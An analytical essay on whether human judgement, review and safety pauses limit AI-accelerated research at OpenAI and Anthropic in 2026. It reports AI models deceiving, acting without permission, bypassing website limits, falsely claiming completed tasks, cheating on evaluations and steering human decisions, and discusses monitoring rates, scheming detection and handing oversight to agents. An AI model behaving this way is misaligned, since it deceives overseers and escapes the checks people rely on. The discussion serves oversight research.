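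OpenAI paused some of its AI work again on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause covered reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Stopping internal use can slow research directly, because staff lose their most capable AI assistants, in addition to the delay in training better ones. OpenAI tested and repaired its defences during the pause and resumed after 11 days, on 1 October.

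During the pause, OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and would push ahead with tasks without asking permission. According to the blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the decision part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users.

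That description makes the case less clear evidence of a safety limit, since companies in any industry hold back products that don't work well. But a research agent that misreports its actions is both a poor product and a safety problem. OpenAI also hoped to train later models from the same base model, so it did not lose all the work that went into GPT-6.1 Astra.

In October, Anthropic continued training its models but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. Anthropic took more than two months to discover one of these actions, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The suspension will last until the company establishes that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, reports The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access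 in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. The company has dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline. This may make it harder to learn how agents behave on the live internet, which is part of what it needs to know before it can trust them there.

### Whether the limits will last

One could reply that all these limits were choices. OpenAI could have kept training, and in August Anthropic argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The two companies had similar technology but made different decisions, so the technology alone does not determine how far safety measures slow research.

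But continuing also carries risks. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left OpenAI without the pause. Further incidents could damage other organisations and lead governments to step in. A company that slows down to avoid these risks still faces a real constraint, even though nothing physically prevents it from going faster.

The pauses were also short, lasting 25 days in total. METR's time horizons double about every 3.6 months, so stopping all progress for 25 days would leave the horizon only about 15% shorter than it would otherwise have been. The effect of the pauses themselves was smaller, because much of OpenAI's research continued. But the 15% estimate leaves out the effect of work that stayed on hold for longer, including the largest planned training run.

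Some restrictions have outlasted the pauses. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has not said what improvements would let it lift the ban. The ban may not slow research much, because the company says training and most evaluations do not need the live internet, and it has built an offline collection of web pages for agents to use instead, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

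The slowdown from monitoring is easier to estimate. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models used. If a company has a fixed number of chips and monitors everything its models do, it gets 1/1.2, or about 83%, as much work out of the chips. In Greenblatt's formula, where the pace of research is proportional to compute^0.45, this slows research by about 8%. The real slowdown should be smaller, because OpenAI does not monitor all its computing this way.

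That estimate leaves out the time people spend on safety. OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if the monitoring system raises a serious alarm about it and they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the company also requires an approved safety case, a structured argument that the work is safe enough, for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. This may add little delay if one safety case can cover many similar jobs, but approval could become a bottleneck if each new kind of experiment needs its own. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) acknowledges that the company's safety requirements slow its releases but does not estimate by how much.

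Competition could weaken these limits. Under OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, Fortune (2025) reported. A company that pauses alone can lose customers and researchers to one that does not, and pausing would be harder for a company that had already fallen behind. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi thought Anthropic had a clear lead with Opus 5.5 and so could hold back its next large models too.

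So far, competition has not forced OpenAI to give up its restrictions. It paused twice within three months, and Anthropic tightened its own rules soon afterwards. But a few months is too short a period to show whether the restrictions will survive competition, especially since both companies were dealing with public incidents at the time.

Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to "increasingly" limit AI progress. He wants voluntary slowdowns to become common until companies have shared safety standards, which auditors and governments would then enforce. Such standards would reduce the advantage of lifting a restriction first. However, Freedman expects that how long companies hold back will depend on both market pressure and how hard it is to verify alignment, and shared standards would not make alignment easier to verify.

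## Measured acceleration inside AI companies

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, found that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast as before, with people still directing the research. This is the strongest evidence that neither poor judgement nor the need for oversight has so far stopped AI research from speeding up.

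### What METR examined

METR's staff studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to thezvi, they had access to benchmark scores, the computing power used for training in each domain, headcount, code counts, spending on agents and internal staff surveys. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff.

Some of the scores came from models that Anthropic had not released. According to The Indian Express, three of these, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. In thezvi's view, the unreleased models rule out an explanation that could be argued from the released models alone, that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and progress otherwise continued at its old pace.

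On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, capabilities have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the past year brought as much benchmark progress as the two years before it. METR also considered the interviews and other internal data, and its overall judgement is that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise METR. Most of the project's staff hold this view, but METR reports that some disagreement remains among them.

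Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its conclusions, but it says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said revealing what drives the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and help others go faster.

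METR's judgement still deserves some trust. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. METR takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access and free use of their models, according to the news site KSL. But Anthropic controlled what METR saw and refused a few requests for data.

### How the index measures progress

Any one benchmark is a poor guide to several years of progress, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Anthropic bases its own version, avoids this by using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together. In a common form of the method, a model of capability C should score

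1 / (1 + e^(−a(C−D)))

on a benchmark of difficulty D, where a describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 0.1, a model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty, 73% when it is ten points higher and 95% when it is thirty points higher. A further ten points would add only three percentage points to the score, so measuring the strongest models takes harder benchmarks. As long as the benchmarks overlap enough, the method can compare two models that never took the same test.

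Anthropic's version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to hugobowne in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. It has few links to public benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits one straight line to the earlier scores and another to the later ones, then divides the later slope by the earlier one.

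The slopes are based on few models. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's trend line for its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6 was fitted to eight models and rose by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend, but the smaller Claude Opus 4.7 was only about one point above it. At that stage, it was hard to tell whether progress had accelerated lastingly or one model was unusually good.

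The ratio of the slopes also assumes that a point means as much at the top of the scale as at the bottom, which is not guaranteed. METR's time horizons offer a partial check because they are measured in hours of human work. Their doubling time fell from about seven months to about 3.6, which is also a 1.9-fold acceleration. The two comparisons cover different periods and models, so the exact match is a coincidence.

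### Compute, reasoning models and other inputs

METR, which had the company's own figures on the growth of its training compute, is confident that faster growth did not cause the acceleration. Training compute has been growing for years, and steady growth helps to produce steady progress, so compute would have to grow faster than before to explain an acceleration.

Greenblatt attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs. For larger runs alone to make overall progress 1.9 times as fast, their contribution would have to rise 3.7-fold. If training compute used to triple every year, it would now have to grow nearly sixtyfold a year (3^3.7), which would be hard to miss in the company's records.

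Other inputs could have grown faster, including staff and the chips used for experiments. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, observes that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, which provides more money for compute. In Greenblatt's formula, a 1.9-fold pace would require research on better algorithms to go 2.35 times as fast. This could happen without any help from AI if the company had 2.35 times both the labour and the experiment chips needed to sustain the old pace. That is a lot, but not absurd for a company growing this quickly.

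METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but it stresses how uncertain that share is and accepts that it may have given too little weight to other causes. It had some basis for separating the effects of AI from those of hiring, because it saw headcount data and records of which staff had contributed to progress.

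Progress may also have sped up because companies changed how they train their models. In April 2026, Epoch AI found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures. Across those three, the best explanation was a separate trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. These models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

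Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about 12 months into METR's 19-month baseline period. If Anthropic's models improved at the old rate for those 12 months and two to three times as fast from then on, progress since October 2025 would be about 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as the baseline average, even with no further acceleration after February 2025. The one-off jump would reduce this effect by raising the baseline.

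The effect almost disappears if the change came earlier. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in its public index to April 2024. If Anthropic's models had followed the same pattern, their progress would already have been fast for nearly all of the baseline period.

METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration, partly because of an unusually low early growth rate, and it thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. But a single change in training would produce one faster, steady rate, and METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further. That fits better with improved models speeding up work on their successors.

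### What a doubling means for judgement

In the earlier example, judgement and review make up 40% of a researcher's work, so her uplift is at most 2.5 if her work must keep the same proportion of each task. Using Greenblatt's formulas, and assuming the same chips, overall AI progress would then be at most 1.4 times as fast as without AI.

If 80% of the increase at Anthropic is due to AI, then AI has made progress there about 1.7 times as fast. That requires an uplift of about 3.7. With a fixed recipe, an uplift that large is possible only if judgement and review make up at most 27% of the work. So at least one of three things must be true: people do less of the work than in the example, other work can partly replace judgement, or the true acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range.

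A looser limit is still possible. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the uplift in the example can rise to at most 6.25, and overall progress to about 2.2 times its pace without AI. Anthropic would then be below the limit but fairly close to it. If AI's contribution rose well above 2.2 while people did the same share of the work, this limit would be wrong too.

METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It considered limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute and data. This counts against limited compute as the explanation for slow automation, but METR did not list researchers' judgement or the time they have for review. A shortage of either could slow algorithmic progress without preventing it. Progress could be twice as fast as before and still be much slower than it would be if good judgement were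 plentiful.

METR has little confidence in its finding on bottlenecks. Its understanding of them changed several times as it received more detailed information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

People also supplied much of the judgement behind the acceleration. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting them, not by making fully autonomous contributions, though they described early signs that more autonomous contributions might come soon. KSL quotes METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic acknowledges that AI's judgement in choosing goals still has large gaps. The doubling is therefore good evidence that human judgement could keep up with a faster pace, but not that AI could have supplied that judgement.

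Review may also have fallen behind without slowing the research. The index would show this only if the missed mistakes lowered the models' benchmark scores. An agent that quietly works around a restriction may score as well as one that does not.

### From a twelvefold gain to a doubling

In informal Slack polls in October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. According to Infobae, METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because individual productivity is not the same as the company's pace.

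Complementary inputs could produce a gap this large. The table shows how much smaller a twelvefold gain becomes when it is converted into overall AI progress. The last column uses Greenblatt's formulas.

| What becomes 12 times as fast | Researcher uplift | Pace of overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the work, σ = 0 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 60% of the work, σ = 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 60% of the work, σ = 1 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
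| All of the work | 12 | 2.9 |

All four results are within METR's range of 1.3 to 3. In the last row, AI speeds up judgement as much as everything else, and the whole reduction from 12 to 2.9 comes from chips and training compute. The gap between the poll and the company's pace is therefore consistent with judgement limiting that pace, but the gap would exist even if judgement did not limit it.

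Timing also explains part of the gap, because the poll describes October, while the index measures progress over a whole year, during most of which staff had weaker models. wunan, writing on LessWrong, quotes a median gain of 2 times among heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in late 2025. The median was about 4 times for Mythos Preview in March 2026, and staff later reported about 6 times for Claude Mythos 5.

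If each figure were a true uplift across the whole job, overall progress would have been about 1.3, 1.8 and then 2.1 times as fast as without AI. The average over five months at the first pace, four at the second and three at the third is about 1.7. The calculation includes no limit from judgement, yet its result equals AI's estimated contribution to the measured acceleration.

Part of that agreement must be luck, because the polls mix medians with averages and cover different groups of staff, and better research can take months to show up in a finished model. wunan also suspects that the early figures were inflated.

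If the October figure is a true uplift of 12, Anthropic's progress should now be approaching three times its pace without AI, and this should be visible in models finished in 2027. If self-reported gains keep doubling while progress stays near twice its pace without AI, either the reports are wrong or something else is holding the company back.

### How Anthropic's own estimates changed

Anthropic's public estimates of the acceleration rose during 2026, but they do not all measure the same thing.

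| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Well short of double |
| Risk report, August 2026 | Significantly faster, but not yet double |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | At least 1.5 times |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 times |
| METR, November 2026 | 1.9 times on the index |

The August estimate, as reported by the financial news service Benzinga (2026), compares Anthropic's research with what it would have been without AI. METR's figure compares recent progress with earlier progress, whatever the cause. A company's pace could therefore double even if AI alone had not doubled it. If AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, its contribution is a factor of about 1.7, which is still "not yet double".

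The last three figures also don't prove that progress kept accelerating through the autumn. All three fall within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and METR says its estimate is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer, unreleased models. More data could have changed the estimate even if the true rate had been constant.

However, the August report's estimate was probably too low even for its time. METR reviewed public and private versions of the report and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration. Anthropic had also become less confident in its assessment, because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy to measure further gains. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August report covered events only up to 15 July, before staff could use most of the unreleased models that METR later examined.

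Anthropic has reasons to prefer both high and low estimates of how much AI speeds up its research. Rapid progress appeals to investors, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. But its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and METR's Ajeya Cotra believes the company has already crossed it. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though he found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised a report with the company's own analysis, including where it stands in relation to that policy.

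Anthropic said in April that the gains came mainly from carrying out engineering work rather than from research judgement. The later estimates don't contradict this, because they measure the size of the gains and not their source. Better engineering alone might have raised the pace 1.9-fold if researchers had enough good ideas waiting to be implemented.

The result was higher than some outside forecasts. Thezvi reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If this means overall progress, it implies a researcher uplift of about 1.4 to 2.0 times. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, put the speed-up in research engineering at about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times some months later.

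The top of Greenblatt's range meets the bottom of METR's, so the forecast could still be right. If it was too low, AI may have helped researchers more than Greenblatt expected, or the company may have turned their extra output into progress more efficiently than the formula allows. Only the second explanation would suggest that chips and other complementary inputs limit progress less than Greenblatt thought.

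### Faster progress where answers are checkable

METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks and is less certain how far the acceleration extends to broader, vaguer ones. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures: its general index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. These have a similar limitation, because all three depend largely on problems with checkable answers.

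Training may explain why progress is fastest there, since reinforcement learning is easiest on tasks that a computer can check. Epoch AI notes that companies began using more of it around the time reasoning models appeared. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will complete half of the software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, if the tasks are easy to check and need few new ideas. The post also nearly doubles its author's estimate of the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, but only to slightly under 30%.

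A research company may benefit greatly from such progress, since much of its engineering is easy to check. But the index could have risen just as fast if agents had become twice as good at engineering every few months and no better at choosing questions. Unreliable judgement could therefore be limiting research, and even limiting it more over time, while the measured pace of progress doubles.

The index could also err in the other direction. METR says the index's growth has sometimes understated the growth in AI's real-world effects. Revenue is one rough measure of those effects, because customers pay for work that benchmarks may miss. According to Todd, the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was on course to grow eightfold in 2026.

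However, combined revenue can accelerate even if no single company's revenue does. Todd calculates that OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic becomes a larger part of it. Suppose OpenAI starts with 90% of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while Anthropic starts with 10% and grows tenfold a year. Their combined revenue then grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

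## Whether more capable AI would remove the limit

Anthropic's research sped up in 2026 while people still supplied much of the judgement. More capable AI might choose and interpret experiments better, leaving people less to correct, or it might check the work itself. Either would help, but people would also need good reason to believe the AI was doing these tasks well.

### Training AI to judge

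Judgement may be an ordinary skill that AI will acquire somewhat later than coding. To train it, a company needs feedback that separates good decisions from bad ones. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, points out that AI research eventually supplies such feedback. An idea for improving a model is hard to judge before it is tried, but benchmark scores later show whether the model improved. However, an agent that learns from one large experiment a month gets only twelve results a year, and luck can distort each of them.

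In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether agents still need people to give them a research direction. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 retrained small models to reduce a particular fault, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In 30 runs the agents started from an experienced safety researcher's idea, and in 30 others they chose where to start. Both sets of runs did about equally well.

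Anthropic's earlier automated researchers, built on Claude Opus 4.6, had progressed more slowly without human directions, so this may reflect better judgement. But Chen and colleagues' agents could read a survey of published research, which other agents had compiled. In one trial without the survey, they closed about 21% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 29% with it. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of a single approach from the literature.

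The agents could be more original when required to be. In two extra runs, an AI judge rejected any proposal it considered too familiar. The judge rated the winning methods more novel than the human ideas, and their benchmark scores were at least as good as before. In a separate audit of the retrained models' behaviour, one of these methods did much better than its less novel counterpart and the other did worse.

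At OpenAI, people still supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Researchers working on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas. Those working on pre-training, the first and largest stage, had developed some ideas jointly with agents. One of them still felt more able than AI to judge which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

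### People and AI checking together

Even an agent with poor judgement would be useful if people could easily recognise its good work. Checking work is often easier than producing it, but this depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes three kinds. Some research tries to raise a number, such as a benchmark score, and anyone can see whether it has risen. In "normal science", such as biology, people have to interpret results, but experiments and mathematics help them settle disagreements. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, people can do little except think about the arguments, and they have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

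Even where checking is easy, confirming a flaw is easier than confirming that there are none. If an AI reviewer reports that an experiment lacks a control group, a researcher can verify this in a minute, but if it reports that the experiment is sound, she has to trust the report or look for flaws herself.

AI and human reviewers can still do better together than either alone if they make different mistakes and the AI is less confident where it is more likely to be wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that agreed with the majority. People then rated the 280 sentences for which its confidence was 62% or less.

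| Who judged the sentences | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the sentences it was unsure of | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the AI's search results and evidence | 91.3% |

In the last arrangement, people judged only 15% of the sentences but cut the AI's errors by nearly 30%. These figures imply that about three quarters of the remaining errors were in sentences that no person checked, because the AI was confident in its wrong answers. Perfect human reviewers would have raised overall accuracy to only about 93.5%.

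Whether the AI helped reviewers also depended on how much of its output they saw. Reviewers who saw its reasoning and verdict as well as its evidence did worse than unaided reviewers on the sentences it had got wrong. Those who saw only the evidence did better than unaided reviewers when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. This benefit disappeared once reviewers had more practice, and by then seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate overall.

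Because Jain and colleagues had a reliable answer for every sentence, they could see that the AI's confidence was well calibrated and choose the best point at which to hand over to people. Nobody has such answers for new research. A company could compile them from past projects, but an AI's confidence may be well calibrated on old questions and still be unreliable on new ones.

Companies have commercial reasons to make AI more reliable. Carlsmith argues that sycophancy and cheating also harm product design, business strategy and AI research, so companies can profit from preventing them. OpenAI asked its researchers what share of their team's staff they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. When a separate question asked about the team's computing power, the median was 30%. A company that values agents this highly will pay to make them more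 reliable.

However, customers pay to fix the errors they notice. An agent that crashes a website loses business the same day, while one that slightly overstates the evidence for a model's safety may lose none for years. The time OpenAI's staff spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, but it rose faster after the security incident in July, so at least part of the increase came from a failure rather than ordinary demand. Carlsmith also warns that companies may automate AI research before biology or other sciences, in which case better methods of checking could arrive too late to help.

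### Errors that get past reviewers

A central argument of *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) is that if companies train agents on reviewers' approval, better training may not remove the errors that reviewers miss. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 results from an agent contain an error, and reviewers catch 80 of these and miss 20. Training on the reviewers' decisions then removes nine tenths of the errors they catch and none of those they miss. Only 28 results in 1,000 now contain an error, but reviewers catch just 8 of these and still miss 20.

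The agent has improved, and people spend much less time sending work back. But the results they accept are hardly more reliable, and because they reject less, they could conclude that checking is no longer worthwhile. The problem would be worse if training also made the agent's errors more convincing. In a test that Bowkis and colleagues cite, GPT-5.5 already claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks 29% of the time. A tester who knows that a task is impossible can easily catch the false claim, but a researcher who sets a new problem doesn't know whether it can be solved.

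AI may also make unfamiliar errors. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent tests whether a model is scheming (pursuing a hidden goal) and names the test file "scheming_test.py". The tested model can read the name and behave well. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not think to look for it.

One remedy is to train on outcomes instead of approval, since a program can look good and still fail in use. But waiting for the most direct outcomes can be too dangerous. The Security Institute note compares this with training an AI to make money. A company could first reward the AI for profits in a simulated trading account, then in a real one, and then for raising the value of a whole business. Each step gives more realistic feedback but risks more money. The company can usually survive a mistake, but nobody can safely release a superintelligent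 AI to find out whether it is misaligned.

Another remedy is to have a second AI look for errors that people miss. The company then needs a reason to trust that AI on questions where people cannot check its answers. Carlsmith distinguishes between judging a piece of work and judging the process that produced it. For example, a detective may believe a suspect's detailed alibi partly because the suspect doesn't seem clever enough to invent it. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence coming from a superintelligence, which could easily invent the details.

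Before trusting an AI with physics problems too hard for people to mark, people could train it on easy problems and test it on moderately hard ones whose answers they know. If the skill carries over, it may carry over again to the hardest problems. Bowkis and colleagues suggest similar tests on research projects that finished after the AI's training data ended, and on tasks that experts can mark but novices cannot. These tests would give people better grounds for trusting an AI reviewer, so the problem is not completely circular. But they still rely on the AI behaving the same way on harder questions, and a scheming AI could behave well only on questions that people can mark.

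### The debate over automating alignment research

These problems are most severe in alignment research, where the work to be checked includes the evidence that an AI is safe to trust. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of agents helps researchers align the next generation and estimate the chance that it is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the new agents help with the generation after them. The plan can fail even if no agent tries to sabotage it, because honest mistakes in the research might lead a company to release a dangerous model.

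Researchers might be overconfident in a conclusion even if every individual study behind it were sound. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming, and ten studies then find no sign of it. An honest model would pass every study, while a schemer would have a 50% chance of passing each. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a schemer would pass them all. The chance that the model is scheming is then about 9%, and a thousand more studies based on the same theory would not bring it below 9%.

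Human researchers share assumptions too, but copies of one model also share their training, and they can produce far more studies than people can compare. *Scalable oversight*, the use of AI to help people supervise AI, often splits a hard question into easier ones. Bowkis and colleagues object that existing methods don't show how to combine the answers when they depend on each other because of shared assumptions or training.

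The best reply so far comes from Chen and colleagues, who picked ten alignment failures that benchmarks can already measure. For each failure, five agents had up to 48 hours to propose training methods and test them on a small model, and each test took about 30 minutes. The score combined three to five benchmarks, and a method scored zero unless it improved all of them. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

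Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the failures, and the agents found a better method for each, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the agents because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Picking the highest of about 150 noisy scores also makes the agents' best method look better than it is.

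In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released version, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. This is a small example of one generation helping to align the next. However, Sonnet 5 was trying to raise this particular score, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

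Bowkis and colleagues could accept all these results, because their argument concerns work with no clear standard of success, including judging whether a set of benchmarks measures what matters. In the experiment, people made that judgement when they chose the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues agree that their results may not extend to such work, and that agents have nothing to optimise when nobody has thought to measure a failure.

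Carlsmith expects much of this remaining work to become easier once agents can do the measurable part. Agents could run huge numbers of experiments on how to supervise AI, how to detect scheming and how well skills carry over to harder tasks, which would give people better tools for judging conceptual research. Carlsmith is optimistic about alignment research that experiments or formal proofs can check, and less so about the rest. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much has to be settled by argument alone. Nobody can run an experiment that would settle what a result on a weak model implies about a much stronger one, even though answering that question may look like normal science.

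*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that structural barriers hold back alignment research more than a lack of AI capability does, and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. Some forecasters expect very capable AI to do most alignment work within a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper argues that this wrongly treats capability as the main constraint. If so, more capable AI would not remove the limit by itself.

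Chen and colleagues' agents found useful methods within hours, without any institution having to change. But people had built the system they worked in, which included validated benchmarks, hidden test data and a monitor that had to approve their code. The monitoring mattered because 39 of the 1,601 methods involved cheating. Better agents may help build such systems, and OpenAI's 77% increase in safety work shows that a company can expand its capacity within months. It is less clear that AI can speed up agreement on what evidence should be enough to release a model, or give anyone the authority to stop a release.

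### Why safety research could fall behind

If progress in AI capability is easier to check than progress in safety, the same agents will speed up capability research more than safety research. Suppose people have to do 20% of the work in capability research and 60% in safety research, and AI does the rest almost instantly. If the mix of tasks stays the same, capability research becomes 5 times as fast and safety research about 1.7 times as fast.

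To keep safety and capability research in their old proportion, the company would have to triple its safety staff or hold capability research to a third of its possible speed. A 77% increase in safety staff would close less than half of the gap. These shares are made up, and safety research need not always match capability research year for year, as long as the safety methods for a given level of capability are ready when AI reaches it.

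The gap could be smaller because the two kinds of research overlap. An agent that cheats on its tests is also bad at improving models, so capability researchers have to deal with some alignment failures to make progress. Evaluation problems that slow safety research would slow capability research too. But Carlsmith notes that the consequences of errors differ. A company can repeat a training run ruined by a hidden error, but it may not get a second chance after an error in the case for releasing a dangerous model.

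Despite their results, Chen and colleagues also think alignment may improve more slowly than capability. Their agents could test about 150 methods per failure because each test was short. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. If each test took three days, five agents working in parallel would need 90 days to try 150 methods.

OpenAI wrote in September that it cannot assume progress in alignment and safety will keep pace. Outsiders have few ways to check whether it does. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR had planned to verify how much of Anthropic's computing power goes to safety, but that this check was dropped partway through the assessment.

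### People could stop checking

Human review could also stop limiting research if companies give it up. Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research use "handoff" to mean the gradual delegation of AI research to agents, including doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. They cite an Anthropic figure that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If none of that waiting were necessary, the sessions could run five times as fast. Some of it may just be people leaving a session open while they do something else, but companies would clearly be tempted to remove the person.

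The temptation also grows as automation advances. If AI's part of the work takes almost no time, cutting people's share from 100% to 90% makes research only 11% faster, while cutting it from 20% to 10% doubles its speed. Companies therefore gain most from removing the last human steps, which may be the ones they kept for safety.

Agents are already taking on larger pieces of work. Between February and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% to 26%. "Leads" means level 4 on Epoch AI's automation scale, at which people still supervise the work and approve the output. Anthropic says Claude is not fully autonomous in any part of the research the company measured. But the average could hide big differences between projects. Claude might lead about a quarter of the tasks in every project, or every task in about a quarter of the projects. Pistillo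 and colleagues want companies to report any line of research in which AI leads every task.

In dedicated safety review on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, people read at most about one in a million transcripts of agent activity. Monitors flag one or two transcripts in a thousand, or about 100,000 a week, and people read about 50 of these after AI has filtered and summarised them. The researcher who set a task may also read the result, which these figures don't count.

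Pistillo and colleagues report that companies expect to complete the handoff in 2027 or 2028, with no human direction, review or authorisation remaining. OpenAI's published goal is more modest. By March 2028, it hopes to have an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. The two could still be the same in practice if supervision becomes a formality.

To test whether AI can replace some human review, a company could hide flawed code changes among its agents' work and count how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. American airports do something similar by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto X-ray screens. If people review less and the company still catches nearly all the planted flaws, AI has probably taken over some of the checking successfully. If more flaws get through, the company has removed the delay by accepting more risk. The results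 would probably somewhat overstate how well the checking works, because reviewers who suspect a test may pay unusual attention and planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones.

The same method works for decisions. People often approve what an agent recommends. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their agent secretly favoured. A company could include some bad proposals among those that need human approval, such as releasing a model without adequate safeguards, and record how often people reject them. It should also publish which decisions it will never delegate. Anthropic is considering such a requirement but has not said which decisions it would cover.

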